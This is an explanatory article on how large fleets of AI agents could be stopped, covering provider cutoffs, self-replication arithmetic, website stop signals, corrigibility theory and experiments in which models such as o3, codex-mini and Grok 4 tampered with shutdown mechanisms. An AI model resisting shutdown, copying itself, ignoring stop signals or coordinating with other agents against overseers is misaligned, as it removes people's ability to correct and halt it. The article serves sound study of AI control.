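The argument also depends on the agents sharing a provider, and many don't. Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French National Centre for Scientific Research, told AFP that no single person controls AI as a whole. In the same report, published by NDTV, Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and in practice when one operator fully controls a centralised system, but much more difficult once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines.

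Suppose that of a million agents, 600,000 use one provider, 300,000 use another, and 100,000 use open-weight models on their owners' machines. If only the first provider cuts off its agents, the other 400,000 keep running. Some of the 600,000 may return, because an operator can set up an agent to try a second provider when the first refuses it. If both providers act together, they stop 900,000 agents, but the remaining 100,000 may have to be stopped one owner at a time.

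The fifty agents in the cupboard are less reassuring for the same reason. A million agents would need an enormous building if they all ran in one place, but spread over hundreds of thousands of homes, they could run on computers people already have, provided the model is small enough. Such models are usually less capable than the best ones on providers' servers, which limits what these agents can do for now.

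Attackers' agents are already spread out in this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reported in November that the firm Infrawatch had counted 10,848 services running automated attack frameworks on 8,105 host machines. These frameworks use groups of agents to probe for weaknesses. Security testers built them for legitimate work, and criminals have adopted them, often running them on open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. A provider that finds a reseller's account can cut off every agent behind it, but the attackers can buy access from another reseller.

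If it took one person an hour to find the owner of each host and get it shut down, 8,105 hosts would take about four years of full-time work. An open-weight model has no provider to shut it off, but if many of the hosts are rented, hosting companies could shorten the work considerably by switching off their own machines.

### One OpenClaw agent with two different models

An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer, so who can stop it depends heavily on which model it uses. Such an agent might start sending fraudulent emails from its owner's account while the owner is on holiday.

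If the agent uses a provider's model, the provider can stop it immediately by blocking the owner's account. The program stays open on the laptop and still runs on schedule, but every request it sends to the model returns an error. It also keeps its instructions, its files and the owner's passwords, so the owner, or anyone with access to the laptop, could enter an API key for another provider and the agent would resume its work.

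If the same program uses an open-weight model stored on the laptop, the model's developer can't recall the files and may not know who downloaded them. The email company can close the account, which ends the fraud but not the agent. The internet provider can cut off the whole household, but the agent can still change files on the laptop. Only someone with access to the laptop or its power supply can end the process.

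One laptop doing this is a nuisance. If 100,000 laptops were doing it, outsiders would need to identify 100,000 households, and it would probably be most useful to contact the email companies. They can't stop the agents, but they could quickly close the accounts the agents use to do harm.

The NCSC's advice ranks network restrictions in four levels. At the strictest level, an agent has no outside connection and its model is hosted locally. No provider can cut off such an agent, but it has few ways to reach other systems and its operator controls the machine. The agent on the owner's laptop also has a local model, but it has none of this isolation.

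### When one stop in ten thousand fails

Even when somebody can reach every agent, some stops will fail. A machine may be offline when the command arrives, or an old version of the program may ignore it. If each stop fails once in 10,000 times, the expected number of agents still running out of a million is

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=100.$$

If each attempt to stop an agent fails once in 10,000 times, an attempt to stop a million agents will leave 100 running on average. If the failures are independent, the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120, and the chance that every agent stops is about $e^{-100}$, which is practically zero. For a 90% chance of stopping all million, each attempt could fail no more than once in about 9.5 million times.

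Sending the shutdown command again works well if the first attempt failed by accident, for example because a message was lost. If the second attempt also fails independently once in 10,000 times, the expected number of agents still running falls from 100 to 0.01. But resending doesn't help if an agent survived because its machine isn't on anyone's list. If ten of the 100 survived for that reason, those ten will keep running however often the operator repeats the command.

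Failures to stop agents may also come all at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures can become correlated when institutions rely on shared models and infrastructure. The same is true when agents share an off switch. If a million agents depend on one switch that fails once in 10,000 times, the average number left running is still 100, as it would be if each agent had its own switch with the same failure rate. But the shared switch stops every agent 9,999 times out of 10,000 and leaves all million running the other time.

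If the agents only send spam, an operator would probably rather leave 100 running every time than risk leaving all million. But if those 100 could start everything again, the single switch looks better because it usually leaves none running. The best arrangement is a central switch backed by separate ones that don't share its weaknesses.

### Survivors that copy themselves

The number of survivors matters much more if agents can make copies of themselves. Let $N$ be the number running, $r$ the rate at which each one makes new copies and $k$ the rate at which people remove them. Then

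$$\frac{dN}{dt}=(r-k)N,\qquad N(t)=N(0)\,e^{(r-k)t}.$$

The agents die out only if $k$ is greater than $r$, which means people have to remove the average copy before it produces a replacement.

Suppose the original stop shuts down 99.99% of a million agents, and each of the 100 survivors makes a copy every two days on average, so $r=0.5$ a day. If people take four days on average to find and remove a copy, $k=0.25$ and the number doubles about every 2.8 days, returning to a million in 37 days. If removal takes one day, $k=1$ and the expected number falls below one in a little over nine days.

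The formula assumes that people can remove a fixed share of the copies, but a team with limited staff can remove only a limited number. If it can remove at most 1,000 a day and $r$ is 0.5, it can keep up with 2,000 copies, which produce 1,000 new ones a day. At 10,000 copies there are 5,000 new ones a day, and the team falls further behind. The number of copies therefore matters in itself, and the same team could have removed them all if it had started when there were fewer than 2,000.

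When few copies remain, chance also affects whether they die out. In the standard version of this model with random births and removals, each survivor's line has a $k/r$ chance of dying out when $r$ is larger than $k$. With $r=0.5$ and $k=0.25$, a single survivor's line has a one in two chance of dying out without any extra effort. The chance that all the lines die out is one in eight with three survivors and negligible with 100. Cutting the number of survivors from 100 to three therefore helps a lot, even if the last three escape.

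The security specialist Nicolas Papernot told AFP that if someone used AI to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, people would have to interrupt all its copies at the same time, "device by device by device". Fixing the weakness that the worm exploits would help more than removing copies one at a time, because the fix lowers $r$ everywhere people install it.

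An agent that uses a provider's model can copy itself by copying only a small program, but all the copies depend on the provider, which can stop them together. An agent with an open-weight model also has to copy the model's files, which may be very large, and find a machine powerful enough to run them. It copies more slowly, but nobody can stop all the copies from one place.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models' success rate on the tasks self-replication would require rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests took place in controlled environments, and the institute thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Success rates on separate tasks also overstate the chance of completing the whole process. If making a working copy takes five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, all five succeed about 8% of the time.

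That is some comfort, though the rise over two years was steep and the models of 2026 are more capable than those the institute tested. Even an 8% success rate isn't necessarily safe, because an agent that can try again every few hours without anyone noticing the failures may make copies faster than people remove them. The institute measured ability, which isn't enough to estimate $r$ or $k$, since these depend on how often agents try and how well people defend their machines.

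### Stopping somebody else's agent

The owner of a website under attack by an AI agent controls the text the agent reads there, but usually can't reach the agent's process, credentials or model. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether website text can act as an off switch. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data, and places a stop signal in the second page each agent visits.

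A signal of this kind fails if the agent never visits the page, if the agent's software strips out the text, or if the agent reads the signal and carries on. KILLBENCH guarantees that the signal is delivered and measures only whether the agent complies, so its results are an upper limit on how well the signals would work in practice.

The best signal, which the researchers' software found by trial and error, was a text designed to convince the agent that its task was illegitimate. Among agents that had not already refused their task, it stopped an average of 47.1% the first time they saw it. A stop command written by hand stopped 46.3%. A legal warning that cited computer-crime laws stopped 22.6%, but almost none of the agents running on an "uncensored" model, whose built-in refusals had been removed.

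Results varied widely between models. Averaged over all the signals, agents on GPT-5.2 stopped 46.2% of the time and those on the open-weight model Gemma4 stopped 8.9% of the time. When agents had instructions to ignore stop signals, which an attacker can add in one sentence, the most effective signal stopped them 16.4% of the time. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as the one between the top two signals, may be due to chance.

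Multiplying the share of agents that read the signal by the share of those that comply gives an estimate of how many stop in practice. If half of a million malicious agents read the signal and 47.1% of those comply, about 236,000 stop at once and 764,000 don't.

The signals also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. Harmless agents running on GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% of their tasks without a signal, 22% with the best signal and 0.8% with the handwritten command. If a million GPT-5.2 agents visited a site and 1,000 of them were malicious, the best signal would stop about 500 of the malicious agents, along with about 566,000 harmless ones that would otherwise have completed their tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only where agents could do the most harm, such as on payment pages, which would reduce the number of harmless agents affected.

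A deeper problem is that this method relies on agents obeying text they happen to read, which is the weakness that criminals exploit in prompt injection. Developers are trying to remove that weakness, and an agent that ignores strangers' commands will probably ignore a stranger's command to stop. A reliable version would need a channel that agents can verify. Lee and colleagues propose one through which a site could state the limits that agents must respect.

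A website owner who knows who runs an agent can contact the operator instead. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC advises organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to see which agent activity comes from them. An organisation can run its agent from internet addresses that outsiders can trace to it, or label what the agent sends. In July this might have saved Hugging Face several days, because neither company knew at first whose agents were attacking.

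Labels of this kind identify the agents of people who want to be identified. An attacker will leave the label off or steal someone else's. Sites could turn away agents that have no verified label, but this would also keep out many harmless agents, at least until labels were common. It also wouldn't stop an agent that was labelled honestly and then went wrong. The site's owner could use that agent's label to find someone to contact, but this would help only if that person responded.

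### Chips that need a licence and measures for the whole world

All AI models, including open-weight models on private machines, run on chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Whoever issued the licences could then cut off an AI system's computing power by withholding one, without having to find where the system was running.

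How quickly this worked would depend on how often the licences had to be renewed. With weekly renewals, a rogue system could run for up to a week after the issuer stopped renewing licences. Hourly renewals would stop it sooner, but a fault in the licensing service could then, within an hour, halt every hospital and bank that relied on the chips, because a lapsed licence stops everything running on a chip.

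Versions of the chip-licensing technology already exist, though the think tank says they would need strengthening against people determined to get round them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the technology into all of them. It wouldn't apply to chips already sold without it, or to an ordinary laptop running a small model. Licences would therefore work best on large systems in data centres, which the operator and the power company can already shut down. They would add the most control where the data centre's owner refuses to shut a system down.

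The 2025 RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* examined three drastic measures governments could take if a hostile AI system had already spread around the world: disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system. It found none of them dependable and warned of serious collateral damage.

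The condition $k>r$ helps explain why. Shutting down the internet would bring $r$ close to zero, but it would not remove any copies, and those still running could spread again once the network came back. It would also cut off many of the people trying to find them. Hunting programs would raise $k$, but they might have to copy themselves to keep up with a system that does, and people would then need a way to stop the hunting programs too. An electromagnetic pulse destroys machines whether or not they hold a copy. Governments would be choosing between these measures only after less damaging ones had failed.

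### What continues after the agents have stopped

Even after every copy of an agent has stopped, a payment that one of them ordered a minute earlier may still go through. Gulf News uses this example to argue that a business has to find out whether each payment is pending, is complete or can still be cancelled. Stopping an agent that has been altering customer records prevents further changes but doesn't correct the earlier ones.

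When agents are stopped, the number of their actions still in progress is roughly the rate at which they start actions multiplied by the time each one takes to finish. If a company's agents order 100 payments a minute and each takes two hours to settle, 12,000 are pending at any moment. Staff can still cancel pending payments if the bank allows it, but not settled ones. If payments settle within seconds, almost none are left to cancel.

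For this reason, delaying risky actions before they take effect can be more useful than a faster kill switch. If a company holds large payments for two hours, its staff have that long to stop a payment before the money is lost. Similarly, if the system keeps deleted files for a week, staff have a week to restore them. But delays also slow work down when nothing is wrong, and businesses often use agents because they want things done quickly.

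Messages are harder to take back. An email to a supplier may lead a person to ship goods, and an instruction to another company's agent may start a task on machines that the sender's operator doesn't know about. Stopping the agent that sent the message does not stop the recipient. To undo the message, the operator needs a record of what its agents sent and to whom so that it can warn every recipient, and each recipient has to act on the warning. The NCSC recommends keeping agents' logs in a form that nobody can alter, which helps the operator keep that record.

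Agents can also give tasks to other systems, which then carry on without them. An agent might rent a server, schedule a nightly task or create a new user account, and all three will outlast it. OpenAI's July agents left keys and code on a server that later agents used. Gulf News warns that people who see a quiet dashboard may think the problem is over while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

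MuleSoft says its restore function returns an agent to the exact state it held before the stop, without anyone having to repair data. This may be true of the agent, but things outside it will have changed in the meantime. If staff cancelled a payment while the agent was paused, the restored agent may act as if the payment went through, or try to send it again. Someone has to check what changed before restarting the agent.

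Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should practise stopping agents before giving them access to anything important. In its "stand-down drill", an organisation tells a whole team of agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and can no longer use its systems. Testing agents as a team matters because one agent may have passed its work to another. A thorough drill would also include a search for scheduled tasks, new accounts and unsent messages that the agents created, since these can remain after the agents lose all their access.

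Other people have to clean up after agents that act outside the operator's own systems. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Each organisation has to work out what the agents saw or changed on its systems, and OpenAI can't do that for them by switching the agents off. If agents copied private data, the organisations can change their passwords, but nobody can make the data private again.

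## When agents accept being switched off, in theory

An agent is much easier to switch off if it does nothing to prevent it. As far as anyone knows, none of OpenAI's agents resisted the shutdown in July, although some had administrator rights over machines that people needed in order to stop them. Theorists have tried to work out when an agent with that kind of access would let people switch it off, and whether the answer changes when there are many agents.

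### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI can have a reason to resist being switched off even if nobody programs it to want to survive. An agent that doesn't care whether it exists still has to keep running to finish most tasks, so staying on is useful for almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses Omohundro's argument to answer people who say an AI has no reason to resist unless it is programmed to want to survive.

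The argument applies only to agents that know people could switch them off and are able to interfere. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example of an agent that falls outside it, since MuZero presumably doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it anyway. An agent that can read its operator's files and run code might be able to learn about a shutdown and interfere with it.

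The argument is also about the goal rather than the individual agent. If another copy would finish the job, stopping one copy does little to hinder the goal, which may be why some of the July agents gave up their own runs so readily. An agent could therefore accept its own shutdown and still have a reason to prevent people from withdrawing the whole model.

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and three colleagues began to formalise the idea in 2015. Their definition, as Thornley describes it, also requires the agent to let people modify it, to repair its shutdown button if the button breaks, and to keep doing all this as it changes itself or creates new agents. Soares and his colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it wouldn't care whether anyone pressed the button. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could get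 was an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. That isn't very reassuring, since any small advantage in disabling the switch would lead the agent to disable it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason an agent would want to keep its off switch. Their game has one agent and one human. The agent is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$, which may be negative. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

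Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete some old files. It estimates a 60% chance that deleting them would be worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Deleting them at once is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ on average. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 on average, because the owner allows the good deletions and blocks the bad ones. The agent therefore does best by leaving the owner able to switch it off.

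If the owner decides correctly with probability $q$, waiting is worth

$$0.6\times10\,q-0.4\times10\,(1-q)=10q-4,$$

which is more than 2 only if $q$ is above 60%. An owner who tosses a coin makes waiting worth 1, so the agent would do better to act. If the agent were 99% sure that the deletion was good, the owner would have to be right more than 99% of the time for waiting to pay. In this example, the agent defers only to someone who is more likely to be right than it is.

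Sometimes an agent should be unwilling to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it.

A designer might try to make the agent more willing to wait by reducing its confidence in its own judgment. Beyond a certain point, this makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. The researchers found that the agent lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from, and an agent with a web browser and a command line has a great many.

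The game also assumes that the agent can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Most importantly, the game assumes that the agent already wants what is best for the human. An agent pursuing a test score gains nothing from learning that its owner would object, unless the objection affects the score.

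### How unreliable the human can be

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where the agent stops waiting under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The second is that the human allows an action worth $U$ with probability

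$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how unreliable the human is. Faced with an action worth $-2$, a human with $\beta=0.5$ wrongly allows it about 2% of the time, and one with $\beta=2$ about 27% of the time. As $\beta$ grows, the decision approaches a coin toss. The agent waits if

$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

Otherwise it acts at once if $\mu$ is positive and switches itself off if $\mu$ is negative.

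When $\mu$ is positive, this follows from comparing the agent's odds with the human's. If the action will either help or harm by some amount $x$, the agent's odds that it helps are $e^{2\mu x/\sigma^2}$, and the human's odds of making the right decision are $e^{x/\beta}$. Waiting is better when the human's odds are higher, which is true for every $x$ when $\mu<\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

An agent with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=2$ waits for a human with $\beta=0.5$, because the limit is then 4. With $\beta=2$, the limit falls to 1 and the agent goes ahead without asking. If the action would either gain or lose 2, the agent's odds of judging it correctly are about 7 to 1, compared with about 55 to 1 for the first human and less than 3 to 1 for the second.

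Agrawal and colleagues don't discuss tired or busy overseers, but it seems reasonable to infer that someone who supervises too many agents has a higher $\beta$. The agent in the example stops waiting for the human once $\beta$ passes 1, so doubling the first human's $\beta$ would bring it to that threshold. Adding agents to a fleet could therefore make every agent in it less willing to wait, even if the agents themselves were no different. This would happen only if the agents noticed that the human had become less reliable, because the formula depends on how reliable they believe the human to be.

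The formula can't describe a human who approves nearly everything. Even when $\beta$ is very large, the human in the model blocks half of all harmful actions, a far larger share than Anthropic's testers blocked. If someone approves 95% of requests whatever they contain, waiting is worth 95% as much as acting. An agent loses little by asking such a person, but the person will rarely block a harmful action.

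The exact limits of 1 and 4 depend on the two assumptions, which *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes as typically unrealistic. The paper derives the agent's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine that choice.

### Two agents that would each wait alone

Agrawal and colleagues then added a second agent. Both agents choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off, and neither sees the other's choice. The researchers call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off.

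A preprint by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates the problem with an example in which the AI systems of two rival countries detect a threat to undersea internet cables. Each system can respond immediately or wait for its government. In each cell, the first number is agent 1's payoff and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
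| Agent 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| Agent 1 switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so again it waits. But if agent 2 acts, agent 1 gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so it acts too. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true of agent 2.

The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Either both agents wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each. Agrawal and colleagues count a group as corrigible only if waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every agent in every equilibrium, so these two agents are not corrigible as a group.

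One could reply that the good equilibrium still exists and is fairly robust in this table. If agent 1 thinks agent 2 will act with probability $q$ and otherwise wait, acting is worth $4-q$ and waiting is worth $6-4q$. Agent 1 should wait unless $q$ is more than two thirds, so a slight suspicion wouldn't start a race.

Having more agents could weaken this reply. Suppose an agent faces many others, and any one of them would do as much damage by acting as agent 2 does in the table. If each has an independent 1% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts passes two thirds once there are 110 of them. The agent would then go ahead without permission, even though it trusted each of the others almost completely.

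The preprint presents the cable crisis as an illustration of its theory rather than a direct case. The theory has one human overseer and agents that all receive the same payoff, while the crisis has two governments with competing interests. The version published at the AAMAS conference in May 2026 replaces the crisis with an example that fits the theory and gives a more worrying result.

### A race between agents with the same interests

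In the published example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same company, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so the joint value is $0.4U_1+0.6U_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other to be worth $-0.48$, with $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=1$. The limit for waiting is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were off.

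Yet the only equilibrium without randomised choices is for both to launch without asking, so there is no better one for them to settle on. If both wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 but could get 0.41 by launching. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Agent 1 then expects $-0.10$, but going back to waiting would leave it with $-0.18$, so it still launches. A gain of 0.02 for one agent is enough to start this, and both end up expecting less than if they had waited.

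Both agents want the company to make money and disagree only about which campaign will do that. If an agent waits, the manager can choose to run only the other campaign, which that agent expects to lose money.

In the model, the agents know each other's opinions but don't revise their own. Two copies of one AI model with the same information would probably agree about the campaigns. If they did, they couldn't both prefer to launch under this division of the budget, because each prefers to launch only if it thinks its own campaign is better.

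### When willingness to wait carries over to the group

Agrawal and colleagues prove that two individually corrigible agents are corrigible together if their payoffs add up, so that both acting is worth $U_1+U_2$. Whatever the second agent does then adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it can't change which option is best. This holds for any number of agents and any beliefs about the payoffs. A million agents sorting a million people's unrelated email might come close to this, as long as the person overseeing them is equally reliable about each one.

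When payoffs don't add up, what matters is the difference an agent's action makes given what the others are doing. If agent 2 acts, the difference agent 1 makes is

$$z=f(U_1,U_2)-U_2,$$

where $f$ gives the value of both acting. Agent 1 waits only if $z$ passes the same test that $U$ had to pass in the game with one agent. For the first advertising agent, $z$ has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, which gives a limit of 0.16, so it launches.

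Even two agents with identical opinions can fail this test together. Suppose each expects its action to be worth 0.4, and acting together brings a bonus of 0.15. With $\sigma=\beta=1$ the limit is again 0.5. Alone, each agent waits, because 0.4 is below the limit. If the other agent acts, the expected difference rises to 0.55, which is above the limit, so it acts too.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the safe case as "knife-edge" and report failures under many other ways of combining payoffs. The term slightly overstates how fragile an individual agent is. In the last example, both agents would still have waited with any bonus up to 0.1, and agents that expected only 0.1 from acting would have waited with a bonus of up to 0.4. But small bonuses can add up in a large group. If 1,000 other agents act and each adds 0.001 to the value of an agent's action, the total bonus is 1. That is twice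 the limit for agents that expect nothing from acting alone, so everyone acting would be an equilibrium even among them.

The research deals mainly with two agents, and the preprint leaves open whether larger groups with non-additive payoffs would find it harder or easier to wait. The model also excludes communication between agents. Communication could help them agree to wait, but it could also help them agree not to, as seems to have happened among OpenAI's agents in July.

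In all of these games, the agent chooses whether to defer, and the rules always let an agent that decides to act get past the switch. But if a model provider can refuse an agent's next request and the agent can't prevent it, the provider can stop the agent regardless of its preferences. Those preferences matter when the agent can reach the controls, or can do the damage before anyone uses them.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

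The agents in these games reason about their choices, but an agent trained by trial and error might learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the human only wanted to keep it dry.

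Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up behaving as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it learns. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates how good each action is in each situation. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the new situation, $\gamma$ the weight given to the future, and $Q(s',a')$ its estimate for taking action $a'$ next. It uses the best next action, even if a human forces it to do something else, so the interruption doesn't lower its estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent really takes next. Forced stops therefore make some situations look worse than they are, and the agent learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa use an action the agent would have chosen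 for itself.

They proved that the method works in simple environments with a finite number of situations, where the agent can always get from any situation to any other. They also proved that a version of it works for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any predictable environment a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being stopped.

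The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so while it is learning, a press of the button must sometimes fail to interrupt it. On one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong suggest, the chance that a press works after $t$ steps is $1-c/\log t$, where the designer picks a $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller $c$ reduces the failures but slows the exploration.

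It is also unclear whether the result applies to the agents of 2026. Developers commonly train language models with policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe in this way. An agent that behaves as though nobody will interrupt it may also leave a mess when someone does. Orseau and Armstrong noted that an agent that people stop every night at 2 a.m. should prepare for it, and that this might need a completely different solution.

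#### Several learners at once

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the single-agent solution doesn't carry over to a group. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is ahead of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a crash. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to follow closely. Adam then no longer dares to brake, even when there is snow on the road, although his brake still works.

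Bob never interrupts his own car, but it learns from what happens to Adam's. Giving each car a learning method that is safe for a single agent wouldn't prevent this. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious operator could exploit the effect by interrupting one agent to teach another something dangerous.

They required instead that what each agent learns from a given situation and set of actions should not depend on the interruptions. If every agent can see what all the others do, fairly realistic conditions on the learning method are enough to ensure this. If each agent sees only its own actions, the same conditions may not be enough, even in very simple games. The researchers could fix that case only by assuming that agents can detect interruptions and so leave the affected experiences out of their training.

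A single company training a group of agents could probably supply such a signal, but agents that belong to different operators usually cannot tell when one of the others has been interrupted. Installing a kill switch is a technical challenge for a fleet spread over thousands of machines, although El Mhamdi and colleagues' statement that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge" is true of a car.

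### Three theorems about useful agents

Thornley asks whether an agent can be useful and still leave its shutdown button alone. He proves three theorems showing that agents whose choices fit some fairly ordinary assumptions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed.

| Theorem | What it assumes about the agent | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| First | It thinks at least one step ahead. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. Its preferences are consistent, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It wants better chances of what it prefers, doesn't care how chances are divided between prospects it ranks equally, and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. | If it prefers the button to stay unpressed, it tries to prevent a press. If it prefers a press, it tries to cause one. |
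| Second | Its preferences are consistent and don't depend on what else is available. It can also compare any two prospects, so it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. | If it has many preferences about how well it does its work, it also has many preferences about when it shuts down. |
| Third | It meets the conditions of the second theorem, cares only about how well it does at each step and when shutdown comes, and will give up something now for more later. | It will sometimes pay a cost now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and a more patient agent will pay more. |

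To illustrate the second theorem, Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover between zero and five facts. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and an agent that meets the conditions can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it cares which run it gets, so it has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed.

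The third theorem shows how much an agent would give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the agent would give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, and sees no value in an extra day on which it discovers nothing. It would then also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. Developers could make the agent less patient, but an agent that won't spend time now for a better result later isn't very useful.

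These results are consistent with the off-switch game, in which a useful agent leaves the switch alone, because the two make different assumptions about the button. In Thornley's first theorem, interfering with the button changes only the chance of a press, and what happens after a press, or without one, stays the same. In the off-switch game, the human presses the button when the action is bad, so an agent that disables it will also go ahead in the bad cases. This gives an agent that trusts the human's judgement a reason not to interfere, which Thornley's theorem leaves out.

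Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident they had solved the problem by training agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. An agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or it might interfere anyway when it had enough to gain.

Thornley is more interested in agents that can't compare every pair of prospects. Someone choosing between two very different careers may prefer neither, even after one employer offers an extra hundred dollars. An agent could have the same attitude to short and long runs while still preferring more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. It would do its work well and have no preference about when people stop it. In 2024, Thornley described this as work in progress. After a first look at the conditions in his theorems, he hadn't found one that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose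 violation would clearly keep the agent from interfering with shutdown.

The theorems are about one agent and its own shutdown button. But according to Thornley, one way an agent could prevent a shutdown is to get other agents to block the button. Training an agent never to touch its own button wouldn't necessarily stop it from asking another agent to block it, or from helping when another agent asked.

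## Experiments on whether models resist or block a shutdown

Thornley's theorems are about idealised agents, so an operator can't use them to predict what a particular model will do. Since 2025 several groups have tested models directly, usually by announcing a shutdown while the model is working and recording what it does next.

### Palisade's maths problems

For *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down. It could allow the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

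OpenAI's o3, the company's most capable model at the time, tampered with the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Nobody had told it not to, so the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all from OpenAI's reasoning series, still sometimes tampered with the shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it.

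Some readers objected that the models had conflicting orders, since they couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. The researchers then told the models to accept the shutdown even if the task was incomplete. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of tests.

Palisade later tested Grok 4, which resisted shutdown most often. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that the model resisted in 92.6% of runs at first and in 72% when told to comply. When the same instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, the rate rose to 97%. Models are supposed to give the system prompt priority over a user's messages, so an operator who moved the instruction there to strengthen it would have made the agent harder to stop. Palisade had seen the same effect in OpenAI's models and couldn't explain it.

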